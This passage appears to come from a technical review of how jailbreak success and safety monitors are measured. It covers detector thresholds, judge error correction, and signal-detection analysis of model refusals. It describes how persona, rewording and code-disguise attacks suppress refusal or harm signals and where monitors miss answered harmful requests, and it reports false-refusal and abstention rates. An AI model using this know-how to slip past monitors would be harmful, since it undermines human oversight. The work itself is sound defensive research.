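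The strict threshold also made the detector miss more attacks. Of 19 Luna replies whose hidden instruction went on to control two later agents, it caught 11 at its default threshold and only one after calibration.

### Recalibrating on the right data, but too little of it

The obvious remedy is to calibrate on benign data that resemble the evaluation data, but such data can be scarce. Karne and Balaji first set their guards' thresholds on 10,000 chat prompts. They then repeated the analysis with 71 benign robot instructions, setting each threshold so that it flagged exactly one instruction (1.4%).

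The chat thresholds were too strict for robots, the opposite of what happened with Dolly. After recalibration, every guard flagged more harmful instructions. When the instruction stated the harm as fact, the share of runs that got past Llama Guard 3 fell from 66% to 19%.

However, each new threshold depended on the one or two highest-scoring instructions. A threshold at the highest of 71 scores could have an actual false-positive rate from about 0.04% to 5%, and one at the second-highest from 0.3% to 7.6%. Qwen3Guard was affected most, with 85% of the stated-harm runs leaking (95% confidence interval 5% to 98%). Letting it flag two of the 71 instructions instead of one cut the leak rate to 19%. This guard separated stated-harm instructions from harmless ones almost perfectly (area under the ROC curve 0.99), so nearly all the uncertainty came from where the threshold was set.

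Even these benign instructions, which came from a robot-safety benchmark, did not match the study's own harmless controls. When Karne and Balaji loosened the thresholds to flag seven of the 71 benign instructions (9.9%), Qwen3Guard flagged 13 of the 51 controls (25%). A stricter setting of Qwen3Guard, which also counts borderline content as unsafe, flagged none of the controls.

### Thresholds that change during a robot's run

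A robot's harm score can rise during an ordinary run, so a single threshold may miss harm early on and raise false alarms later. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this in *RedVLA* with a guard for the robot policy π₀. They provoked unsafe behaviour by placing hazards such as knives where the robot would run into them, then trained a small network to compute a risk score from π₀'s internal activity at every step.

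The guard's threshold is a curve over time instead of a single number. Each safe run is stretched or compressed to 100 equal time bins, and the threshold for each bin is the 95th percentile of the safe scores in it. During a new run, the guard averages the score over three steps and halts the robot if the average crosses the curve.

A 5% false-positive rate in each bin can halt more than 5% of safe runs, because each run's score has 100 chances to cross the curve. About 5% would be halted if the same few runs scored high throughout, rising to about 40% if each run behaved like ten independent stretches. Zhang and colleagues write that the curve reduces false positives compared with a threshold based on each run's highest score, but it can't do so if the percentiles are set separately for each bin. A run's score in any one bin is never above its highest score, so the curve is never above the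 single threshold and must halt at least as many runs. Keeping the false-positive rate at 5% over whole runs would require raising the curve until 95% of safe runs stayed below it from start to finish.

The results are consistent with a false-positive rate that depends on the task. On tasks that the guard had seen in training, it cut the attack success rate from 90.9% to 31.4%, and π₀'s success on benign runs fell by 4.1 points. On two unseen tasks, the attack success rate fell from 98.3% to 46.7%, and benign success fell by 10 points. The guard may have halted a larger share of benign runs than these drops suggest, since halting a run that would have failed anyway doesn't lower the success rate. The guard exists only for π₀, so the study can't show whether the same procedure would give other policies the same false-positive rate.

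*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) reports rates for two policies. Its detector looks for printed patches that confuse a robot's vision. It uses the robot's joint sensors to calculate where the arm should appear in the camera image, and the policy's visual features to estimate where the policy places the arm. The score is the distance between these two positions.

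The thresholds were deliberately calibrated on benign data that was harder than the data expected in use. Patches of random noise were pasted onto clean images, and the thresholds were set to flag less than 5% of the patched images. On clean images without the noise, they flagged an average of 1.7% for OpenVLA and 0.9% for π₀, and between 0% and 3.0% depending on the group of tasks. A rate below the target is the safer error for a defence that must not interrupt ordinary work, but the two policies still had different false-positive rates.

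The difference could be due to chance, but it still affects the comparison. The detector caught 97.8% of attacked images on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π₀. Under the normal model, those averages correspond to a d′ of about 4.1 and 3.9. If the π₀ threshold had also flagged 1.7% of clean images, the detector would have caught about 96.3% of the attacks. The thresholds may therefore account for more than half of the four-point gap in detection rates. This estimate is rough, partly because OpenVLA faced eight kinds of attack and π₀ four.

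### What conformal calibration guarantees

Several of these methods are forms of conformal prediction, a family of techniques that use a calibration set to control error rates without assuming any shape for the score distribution. In the version relevant here, the threshold τ is the k-th largest benign score, with k equal to (n + 1)α rounded down. The guarantee is

P(S_new > τ) ≤ α

where S_new is the score of a new benign run. Angelopoulos and Bates emphasise that it holds for any score, even a useless one. A detector that returned random numbers would keep its false-positive rate at or below 5% and would also flag about 5% of attacked runs.

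The probability is an average over all the calibration sets the evaluator might have drawn, so a particular threshold can have a true false-positive rate of 8%. It is also an average over all benign runs, so a threshold could flag 5% overall by flagging half of the runs on a task that makes up a tenth of the data and none of the runs on other tasks.

The conformal guarantee requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that shuffling them all together would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Independent runs from the same model on the same mix of tasks satisfy this condition. An attack is an attempt to break it, so the guarantee doesn't cover how many attacked runs the detector will flag unless the attack has no effect.

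A new task breaks the same assumption, and the false positives it causes look just like flags from an attack. On the tasks that raised model A's benign scores by half a standard deviation, an attack with no effect would appear to succeed 12.6% of the time. If the new tasks raise only one model's scores, that model will appear more vulnerable. Running the same tasks without an attack would reveal the error.

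Per-model thresholds have a formal basis in this theory. Angelopoulos and Bates show that calibrating separately within each group of data makes the guarantee hold for each group, and the groups can be target models or tasks. Grouping by task would keep one difficult task from producing most of the false alarms. But dividing the data leaves fewer runs for setting each threshold. Splitting 200 benign runs across ten tasks leaves 20 per task, barely above the minimum of 19 for α = 5%, and the true false-positive rate on any one task could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 17%.

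## Does the detector make different errors on different models, and can they be corrected?

Setting a separate threshold for each model controls how often the detector flags benign runs, but not how often it misses real harm or flags harmless outputs in attacked runs. Below, TPR is the share of truly harmful outputs that the detector flags, with harm usually judged by people, and FPR is the share of harmless outputs from attacked runs that it flags.

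### How the errors enter the measured rate

Suppose an attack truly succeeds on a share θ of runs. (Chouldechova and colleagues call this share α, a letter that has so far meant the intended share of flagged benign runs.) Out of 1,000 attacked outputs, 1,000θ are harmful, and the detector flags a fraction TPR of them. The other 1,000(1 − θ) are harmless, and it flags a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two groups and dividing by 1,000 gives

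expected measured rate = TPR·θ + FPR·(1 − θ)

In their example, an attack succeeds half the time on each of two systems, and the detector classifies 80% of the outputs correctly on both, but the expected measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures determine the detector's error rates. With half the outputs harmful, accuracy is (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2, so an accuracy of 0.8 means that TPR − FPR is 0.6. The measured rate is (TPR + FPR)/2, so TPR + FPR is 0.92 on the first system and 1.20 on the second.

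| System | True success rate | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| Y | 50% | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

Under the normal model, the detector's d′ for harm is 1.7 on X and 1.8 on Y, so it distinguishes harmful from harmless responses about equally well on both systems. Its criterion is 0.14 on X and −0.38 on Y, so its effective threshold is about half a standard deviation lower on Y.

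If the detector had the same error rates on both models, it couldn't reverse their order. The measured gap would be the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is between 0 and 1 for any detector that beats chance, so the gap would only shrink. But the error rates differ. At a true attack success rate of θ, the measured rate is 0.6θ + 0.16 on X and 0.6θ + 0.30 on Y, so X could be up to 23 points more vulnerable than Y and still get the lower measured rate.

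### Equal benign rates, unequal errors

A benign false-positive rate can't be used to estimate TPR, because TPR depends on harmful outputs, which benign runs rarely contain. It is also a poor estimate of FPR on attack runs, because a failed attack produces a different kind of harmless output from an ordinary request. Suppose the detector's threshold is set separately for two models so that it flags exactly 5% of benign runs on each, and it catches 90% of harmful outputs from both. An attack works half the time on each model. When it fails, the first model refuses in one line, and the detector flags 2% of these refusals. The second model explains at length why the request is dangerous, and the detector flags 30% of these explanations. The measured attack success rates are again 46% and 60%.

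Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but seldom made this mistake with other models. Another team had to filter out responses that contained only an end-of-text marker because its judge flagged them.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured how far hit rates on harmful requests can differ when flag rates on benign prompts are equal. The monitors screened requests instead of outputs, so a flag meant a caught attack. Karne set every monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary chat prompts, then tested it on 647 harmful requests, each written in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same intent. The target model, Gemma-4-31B, responded eight times to each version, and Karne counted a version as answered if at least one response complied. Gemma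 answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

A monitor is most useful on requests that the model would answer, but the monitors tended to miss those. They caught refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. The highest ratio was for Llama Guard 3 on indirect requests, where it flagged 26% of those Gemma refused and 4% of those it answered. With thresholds loosened to flag 10% of benign prompts, the four monitors that read only text still had an average ratio of 1.7. Severity might explain part of this, since a model may answer the milder requests while monitors flag the worse ones. But the combined ratio for those four monitors stayed above 1 in all eight categories of harm.

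When Karne repeated the test with Qwen3-32B as the target, the text monitors' flags stayed the same because these monitors take no input from the target model. But Qwen answered 482 of the indirect requests, and Llama Guard 3's ratio fell to 3.4. That implies a hit rate of about 9% on the requests Qwen answered, compared with 4% for Gemma. The monitor's hit rate on answered requests therefore depended on the target model, even though its flags and threshold did not change.

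Karne also retrained another monitor, Qwen3Guard, on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings. Qwen3Guard's hit rate on held-out indirect requests that Gemma answered rose from 24% to 89%, with the threshold reset to flag 1% of the same benign prompts.

### What human labels show

Measuring TPR and FPR on outputs requires people to label them. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the majority verdict of three annotators on 596 outputs, of which about 45% were harmful. One judge was HarmBench's trained classifier, and the others were small general chat models that Gao prompted to act as judges. Gao reports each judge's TPR, accuracy and precision (the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful), from which the other columns follow:

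| Judge | TPR | FPR | TPR − FPR | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 0.81 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 0.52 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 0.16 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 0.05 | 3% |

The measured success rate on the same 596 outputs could therefore be 53% or 3%, depending on the judge. The low figures may partly reflect the prompts, which Gao didn't tune, and larger judges would probably do better. The outputs came from many target models, but Gao didn't break down the errors by target, so the results are evidence that judges differ from one another, not that one judge makes different errors on different models.

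Better judges exist. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six on two sets of human-labelled responses. JADES, which splits a harmful request into sub-questions and scores how well the response answers each, did best. It agreed with people on 92.3% of 400 responses, with an FPR of 5.8%, and on 95.2% of 330 others, with an FPR of 3.9% and a TPR that works out at about 92%. The second set contained no refusals, so easy cases don't explain the result. JADES's developers built the first set, which may have favoured it there, but it came first on both.

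These figures are hard to reconcile with *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which found that judges performed close to chance. That audit used 100 HarmBench requests to test five kinds of attack on four target models. People rated the outputs from 1 to 5, and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. For one analysis, the researchers balanced harmful and harmless outputs within every pairing of attack and target model, which left 2,746 outputs. When the attack only repeated the plain request, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Mu and Gao reported accuracies of 88% and 90% for the same classifier on their mixed sets.

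The main reason is probably that people in the audit labelled only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This removed nearly all the plain refusals, which any judge gets right, and kept the harmless outputs that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of the 6,642 outputs harmful and 5,205 harmless. Its percentages instead put most outputs in the harmful group, but the counts fit its statement that outputs become rarer as the harm rating rises.

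The coin-flip result therefore underestimates accuracy on all attacked outputs. It is more relevant to attacks that try many times and keep whatever the judge flags, because they select outputs in much the same way. Over hundreds of tries, even a judge with a 1% FPR will probably flag something harmless, so for these attacks TPR and FPR must describe the verdict on the whole set of tries.

The audit is also the most direct evidence that the detector's errors depend on the target model, but this evidence is weaker than it appears because each pairing of attack and model had only about 140 balanced outputs on average. With samples of that size, a 13-point gap in accuracy is only slightly more than chance would produce. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the errors are mostly false positives or false negatives, as was the case for X and Y.

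### Rewording the judge's instructions

A judge that returns only "harmful" or "harmless" has no numerical threshold to adjust, but changing its instructions can have a similar effect. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge assessed six target models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests, sent without any jailbreak.

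The measured rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge's prompt, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. Rewording the prompt without changing its structure or its description of the judge's role moved DeepSeek's rate by up to 20.1 points. Most of the variation came from copyright requests, where the combined harmful rate moved by 39.6 points, while no other category moved by more than 5.4 points. A stricter prompt, like a lower threshold, therefore has the most effect on a model that produces many borderline outputs.

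The rankings were fairly stable across prompts. The average Kendall's τ between two prompts was 0.89, so they disagreed on average on fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models. The disagreements were concentrated among models with similar rates. GLM-5 looked worse than Claude Sonnet under one prompt (7.9% against 5.8%) and better under another (15.0% against 16.8%). The order of these two changed between prompts in 84% of Zhang's resamples of the requests. Claude Sonnet was also the judge, and some judges favour their own outputs, but its position in the middle of the ranking is enough to explain the instability. Zhang had no human labels, so the study measures how much the prompts disagree but can't show which of the 12 prompts was most accurate.

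### Undoing the errors

If an evaluator knows TPR and FPR, solving the relation for θ recovers the true success rate:

θ = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The measured rate would equal FPR for an attack that never works and TPR for one that always works. The formula calculates how far the measured rate is above FPR, as a fraction of the gap between FPR and TPR. This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for X and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for Y.

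Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* use a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison in the audit, this moved an attack that keeps the best of many tries from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction removes false positives but doesn't add back the harmful outputs the judge missed. Precision also depends on the share of outputs that are harmful, so a value measured on one attack doesn't carry over to another. Gao's HarmBench classifier had a precision of 0.835 when 45% of outputs were harmful. If an attack worked only 5% of the time and the classifier's TPR and FPR stayed the same, the measured rate would be 20%. Multiplying by 0.835 gives 17%, while the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 5%.

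The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by TPR − FPR, so it magnifies errors in the measured rate more as that difference shrinks. A one-point error becomes 1.7 points when TPR − FPR is 0.6, and about 19 points for Gao's weakest judge. When TPR equals FPR, the detector flags harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate, and no formula can recover θ from its verdicts.

TPR and FPR are also estimates, which adds more error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate. If m is the measured rate on n attacked outputs, and people have labelled n₁ harmful and n₀ harmless outputs, it is

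[m(1 − m)/n + θ²·TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀] / (TPR − FPR)²

With 1,000 attacked outputs, 100 labelled outputs of each kind and a true success rate of 50%, the formula gives these margins:

| TPR | FPR | TPR − FPR | 95% margin on the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.9 | ±5 points |
| 80% | 20% | 0.6 | ±11 points |
| 60% | 40% | 0.2 | ±37 points |
| 55% | 45% | 0.1 | ±76 points |

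The uncorrected gap between X and Y is 14 points with a margin of error of about 4, which looks conclusive but is spurious. The corrected gap is zero, with a margin of about 15. Most of that uncertainty comes from the human labels, so running more attacks would barely reduce it.

The labels may even be more useful without the correction. If people label a random sample of 200 of X's attacked outputs, the harmful share of that sample estimates θ to within about 7 points, compared with about 10 after correcting the detector's rate. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise. If half the outputs are harmful and the detector is equally accurate on harmful and harmless ones, the detector must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to be more precise. None of the seven judges they tested on a benchmark of chatbot preferences met their condition, though one did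 on another benchmark. JADES's error rates on Mu's second set would meet it comfortably.

### One set of error rates, or one for each model?

Labelling outputs from every model is expensive, so evaluators may want to estimate TPR and FPR once and use them for all of them. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the share of harmful outputs differs between the labelled set and the set being evaluated, provided that the judge's error rates are the same on both. Those error rates may differ between target models.

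Using Y's error rates to correct X gives (0.46 − 0.30)/0.60, or 27%, so X appears 23 points safer than Y. Pooling equal numbers of labels from both systems gives a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23%, which correct the rates to 38% for X and 62% for Y. The gap is still about 23 points because applying the same error rates to both systems divides the measured gap by TPR − FPR, which is 0.60 in both cases. If the detector is imperfect but beats chance, a shared correction always widens the measured gap and never reverses it, so it can't fix a ranking that the detector's errors have reversed.

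Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on real data, though with correct answers instead of harmful outputs. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions. A judge read their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the right choice. The answer key gave each model's true accuracy. Fiedler used a third of the questions to estimate the judge's error rates and the rest to compare the models. With Mistral Large as the judge, the gaps were as follows, in percentage points and with 95% intervals in brackets:

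| Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |

In biology, the uncorrected result had the wrong sign. Applying the same correction to both models made the error much larger, yet the result still looked conclusive. Correcting each model separately removed this false certainty but left an interval too wide to be useful, because the detector's TPR − FPR was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

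Separate correction also needed twice as many labels. Checking first whether the judge performs equally well on both models doesn't avoid this, because the check also needs labels from both. The check can also miss differences that matter. In maths, the difference in TPR − FPR between the two models was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction still produced a clear gap between models that were practically tied.

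Fiedler had more success with another method, PPI++. It takes the rate that people find in a labelled sample of a model's outputs and adjusts that rate for the difference between the judge's rate on the sample and its rate on the remaining outputs. The weaker the judge, the smaller the adjustment, so a useless judge leaves the human estimate almost unchanged. With the same total number of labels as the shared correction, PPI++ estimated the gap at −0.9 points in maths and +14.9 in biology. The biology estimate had the right sign but was three times the true value, which fell outside its interval (+5.9 to +23.7).

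Lee and colleagues criticise methods of this kind because they become biased when the share of positive cases differs between the labelled sample and the outputs being evaluated. Fiedler's labelled questions were a random third of the whole set, so that problem didn't arise. The two papers therefore give compatible advice. PPI++ is the better choice when people can label a random sample of each model's attacked outputs. An evaluator using labels from an earlier study needs the Rogan–Gladen correction and good reason to think the detector's errors haven't changed.

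### Correcting a rate and moving a threshold

Correcting a rate changes only the total, whereas moving a threshold changes the verdicts on individual runs, and therefore TPR and FPR. If the evaluator raises Y's threshold by about half a standard deviation, the normal model gives a TPR of 78%, an FPR of 15% and a measured rate of 46%, the same as X's. The comparison is then fair, although both rates are still 4 points too low. Correcting Y's new 46% with its old error rates would give 27%, so the evaluator has to re-estimate the error rates after every threshold change.

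Finding the right threshold for Y required knowing which outputs were harmful, which can't be learned from benign runs alone. The correction also worked only because the detector's d′ was nearly the same on both systems. In Fiedler's biology test, the judge's d′ was about 0.3 on Gemma's answers and 2.0 on Qwen's, so no choice of thresholds could have made both the false-positive and false-negative rates match across the two models.

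Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, adjust the threshold on the measured failure rate rather than the one on the harm score. To certify that a model's true failure rate is below some limit L, they calculate the rate that the judge would measure if the true rate were L, which is FPR + (TPR − FPR)·L. For a limit of 10%, this rate is 22% on X and 36% on Y, so a measured rate of 30% would be too high for X and low enough for Y.

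They then lower the cut-off to allow for sampling error, so that a model at the limit passes no more than 5% of the time. With 1,000 attacked outputs and 100 labelled outputs of each kind, X's cut-off falls from 22% to about 16%. X's FPR is also about 16%, so X would pass only about half the time even if the attack never worked. Labelling 1,000 harmless outputs instead of 100 would raise the cut-off to about 19%, and X would then pass nearly every time.

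## Does a lower attack success rate mean a model recognises harm better or refuses more?

Correcting a harm detector's errors gives a better estimate of how often an attack succeeds, but it doesn't show why attacks succeed less often on one target model than another. The model with the lower rate may be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may refuse more requests of both kinds. An evaluator can find out by treating the target model itself as the detector, counting refusals of harmful requests as hits and refusals of harmless ones (false refusals) as false alarms.

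The theory treats the model as if it assigned each request a level of perceived harm and refused whenever that level passed a refusal threshold. (This threshold belongs to the model and is separate from the harm detector's.) By the usual formulas for d′ and c, the model refuses a share Φ(d′/2 − c) of harmful requests and Φ(−d′/2 − c) of harmless ones. If it answers everything it doesn't refuse, the rates are:

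| d′ | c | Complies with harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 31% | 7% |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 16% | 7% |

With d′ at 2, moving c from 0 to 0.5 raises compliance with harmful requests from 16% to 31% and cuts false refusals from 16% to 7%, although the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before. A developer could bring compliance back down to 16% by making the model refuse more readily, which raises false refusals to 16%, or by raising d′ to 2.5, which can leave false refusals at 7%. An evaluator who tests only harmful requests would see the same improvement either way.

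### What system prompts change

Gupta and Tanwisuth measured how much a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) shifts each parameter. They ran 13 models under 72 system prompts while keeping the users' requests the same. The system prompts came from eight families, including one that told the model to refuse unsafe requests and another that told it to answer directly. Each family had vague versions, explicit versions, and explicit versions that also covered what to do when in doubt.

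They report each effect as a partial η², which is the variation the effect explains as a share of that variation plus whatever the analysis leaves unexplained:

| What varied | Partial η² for d′ | Partial η² for c |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Family of system prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of system prompt | 0.014 | 0.188 |

System prompts mostly changed how willing a model was to refuse. All 13 models refused more readily under the "refuse" prompts (average c of 0.30) than under the "answer" prompts (0.55). At a d′ of 2.4, roughly the study's average, switching from the "refuse" to the "answer" prompts would raise the share of unsafe requests that a model doesn't refuse from 18% to 26%, and lower false refusals from 7% to 4%. Clearer prompts also made models refuse more, but had no reliable effect on d′.

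The same can't be assumed for a comparison between models, because the models differed greatly in both parameters.

The study is a poor basis for ranking its three commercial models. The ten open models were each tested on 850 requests, but because of the cost, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested on only 28 to 30. The set common to all 13 models had 20 safe and 8 unsafe requests. Refusing seven of the eight unsafe requests instead of six can raise d′ by nearly 0.5, which is more than the gap between GPT-6 Astra (3.14) and Claude Opus 5.5 (2.88). The finding about system prompts is more reliable, because the prompt family still had a larger effect on c (0.215) than on d′ (0.060) across the 28 common requests.

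These figures also cover only explicit refusals. Gupta and Tanwisuth count a clarifying question or a safe alternative as a failure to refuse, even though neither gives an attacker what they wanted, so a low hit rate in this study needn't mean a high attack success rate. The automated judge that labelled the replies also had trouble with such cases. It agreed with a human rater on 72 of 105 replies overall, but on only 5 of the 27 that the rater considered safe help.

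### Two updates that lowered the same rate

A benchmark of AI agents shows how the two parameters can move between versions of a model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other differs in a single respect, such as a contradictory instruction or a broken tool, so the agent should decline or ask a question. Abstaining from the altered task is a hit, and abstaining from the original is a false alarm. None of the tasks involves an attack, but the calculation is the same. The two rates below follow from the published d′ and c:

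| Model | d′ | c | Abstains when it should | Abstains when it should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.27 | 0.49 | 56% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.32 | 0.76 | 46% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.37 | 0.13 | 71% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.78 | 0.47 | 66% | 9% |

Both newer models abstain less often when they should, so both updates look worse on that rate alone. DeepSeek's update mainly made the model more inclined to act. GPT-5.5 also became more inclined to act, but it distinguishes the two kinds of task better than GPT-5.4 did. If d′ had stayed at GPT-5.4's 1.37 while false abstentions fell to 9%, GPT-5.5 would have abstained on only about 50% of the altered tasks instead of 66%.

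There is good evidence that DeepSeek's criterion moved, since the 95% interval for the change runs from 0.14 to 0.41, but weaker evidence that its discriminability (d′) stayed the same. Treating the published intervals for the two versions as independent gives a margin of about ±0.35 on the change in d′, so it could have improved or declined modestly.

Differences between developers' models can also come almost entirely from the criterion, c. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had nearly the same d′ (1.73 and 1.78), but c was 0.01 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.47 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 abstained on about 80% of the tasks where it should have, compared with 66% for GPT-5.5, but it also abstained on 19% of the tasks it should have carried out, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5.

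### Comparing refusals with a monitor

If a model recognises a request as harmful but answers it anyway, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity might still catch the request. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* introduces such a monitor, Latent Guard, which measures whether a model's activity on a new request is closer to its average activity on harmful requests or on harmless ones.

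Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested this idea on 15 open models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. To compare a monitor with refusal at equal false-alarm rates, they counted how many harmless prompts each model refused and set the monitor's threshold to flag the same number of them. The harmful prompts were reworded, framed persuasively or wrapped in jailbreaks, and many of the harmless ones sounded alarming.

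The median refusal rate across models was 4.5% for harmless prompts and 32% for harmful ones. At the same false-alarm rate, a version of Latent Guard that read the model's activity just before the reply began caught a median of 44% of the harmful prompts. The median gain within a model was 7.4 percentage points. Assuming normal distributions, the median rates give a d′ of about 1.5 for the monitor and about 1.2 for refusals.

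Mishra and colleagues argue that part of the monitor's advantage comes from a poor measure of refusal, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that models recognise more harm than they act on. They had identified refusals by searching the replies for stock phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial, sanitised or unconventional refusals. An evaluator who counted every reply without a stock phrase as a successful attack would make a much larger error.

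The monitor also seems to track the model's decision more than the harm in the request. To test this, Mishra and colleagues compared pairs of models on prompts that only one of the two refused. A score that depended only on the request couldn't match both models' opposite decisions, but scores taken just before the reply tended to follow each model's own decision. Of the 38 monitors in the study, every one that clearly outperformed refusal closely followed the model's decision in this way. Such a monitor picks up near-refusals that a yes-or-no count leaves out, but it also misses the harms that the model misses.

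When Latent Guard instead read the activity at the end of the user's request, it depended much less on the model's decision, but it caught only 23% of harmful prompts. It caught fewer than refusal did in 13 of the 15 models and no more in the other two.

### What an attack can change

An attack can make a harmful request look less harmful to the model, or it can make the model less willing to refuse at the same level of perceived harm. Suppose that, without an attack, harmful requests have an average perceived harm of 2 and harmless ones 0, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the model refuses anything above 1. Several different attacks could raise compliance with harmful requests to 50%:

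| What the attack does | Perceived harm of harmful requests | Perceived harm of harmless requests | Refusal threshold | Complies with harmful | Refuses harmless | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2 | 0 | 1 | 16% | 16% | 2 |
| Disguises harmful requests | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 16% | 1 |
| Makes the model less willing to refuse | 2 | 0 | 2 | 50% | 2% | 2 |
| Makes every request look milder | 1 | −1 | 1 | 50% | 2% | 2 |
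| Makes all requests look alike | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The harmless requests in each attacked row have gone through the same attack as the harmful ones. For instance, a jailbreak that asks the model to play a character would also be wrapped around a request for a bread recipe. The model refuses 16% of plain harmless requests, so comparing those with attacked harmful requests would give a d′ of 1 for all four attacks and hide the differences between them.

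The control can show whether the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests under attack. But it can't show whether the attack makes every request look milder or makes the model less willing to refuse, because both produce the same refusal rates.

### Building the control

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) shows what this control can reveal. It describes a detector built to trigger a refusal when a request is harmful. At first the detector also fired on 78% of harmless requests inside a jailbreak wrapper, so it was largely responding to the wrapper. After the researchers added wrapped harmless requests to its training examples, it fired on none.

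The harmless requests should match the harmful ones in everything except the harm. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) puts each harmful request and its benign counterpart in the same position within the same wrapper, such as a historical case analysis. The counterpart keeps the topic and requested format but drops the harmful aim. Writing such pairs is error-prone. One "benign" counterpart still contained a harmful request, and another pair was malformed. Removing both pairs changed the main effects by less than one percentage point, but nobody had independently checked the remaining counterparts. Human checks matter because a correct refusal of a mislabelled request would be counted as a false refusal.

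Mishra and colleagues tested Latent Guard, reading at the end of the request, on 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests with the same kinds of jailbreak wrapping. They added the share of harmful requests it missed to the share of harmless ones it flagged. Random guessing would give a sum of 100%, and Latent Guard's was between 78% and 96%, depending on the model. A different threshold would mostly exchange one error for the other, because the scores for harmful and harmless requests overlap heavily. Llama Guard 3's sum on the same requests was 50%, so the wrapping hadn't removed all evidence of harm from the text.

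The control becomes less useful when an attack nearly always works. In the same study, the typical model refused 65% of harmful requests with surface changes such as slang or misspellings, but only 5% of those framed persuasively. The test set had no persuasively framed harmless requests, so the cause of the drop is unclear, and adding some might not have settled it. If d′ were still 2, the model would refuse only about one such harmless request in 8,000, so a test of 300 would probably find no refusals. But it could also find none if the true rate were 1%, which would mean a d′ of about 0.65.

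A graded measure can still be informative when a model answers nearly all attacked requests. For open models, Mishra and colleagues calculated the probability that the reply would begin with a refusal. An evaluator could check whether this probability is higher for attacked harmful requests than for attacked harmless ones.

### Looking for the cause inside the model

Internal measurements might distinguish a drop in perceived harm from a drop in willingness to refuse, which refusal rates can't always do. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that models represent harmfulness and refusal in different directions of their internal activity, and that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal intact.

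In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of successful attack. Attacks that assigned the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Attacks that rewrote the request did the reverse, and attacks that disguised the request as code suppressed both signals. In all three cases, some harmfulness signal returned once the model began writing its answer.

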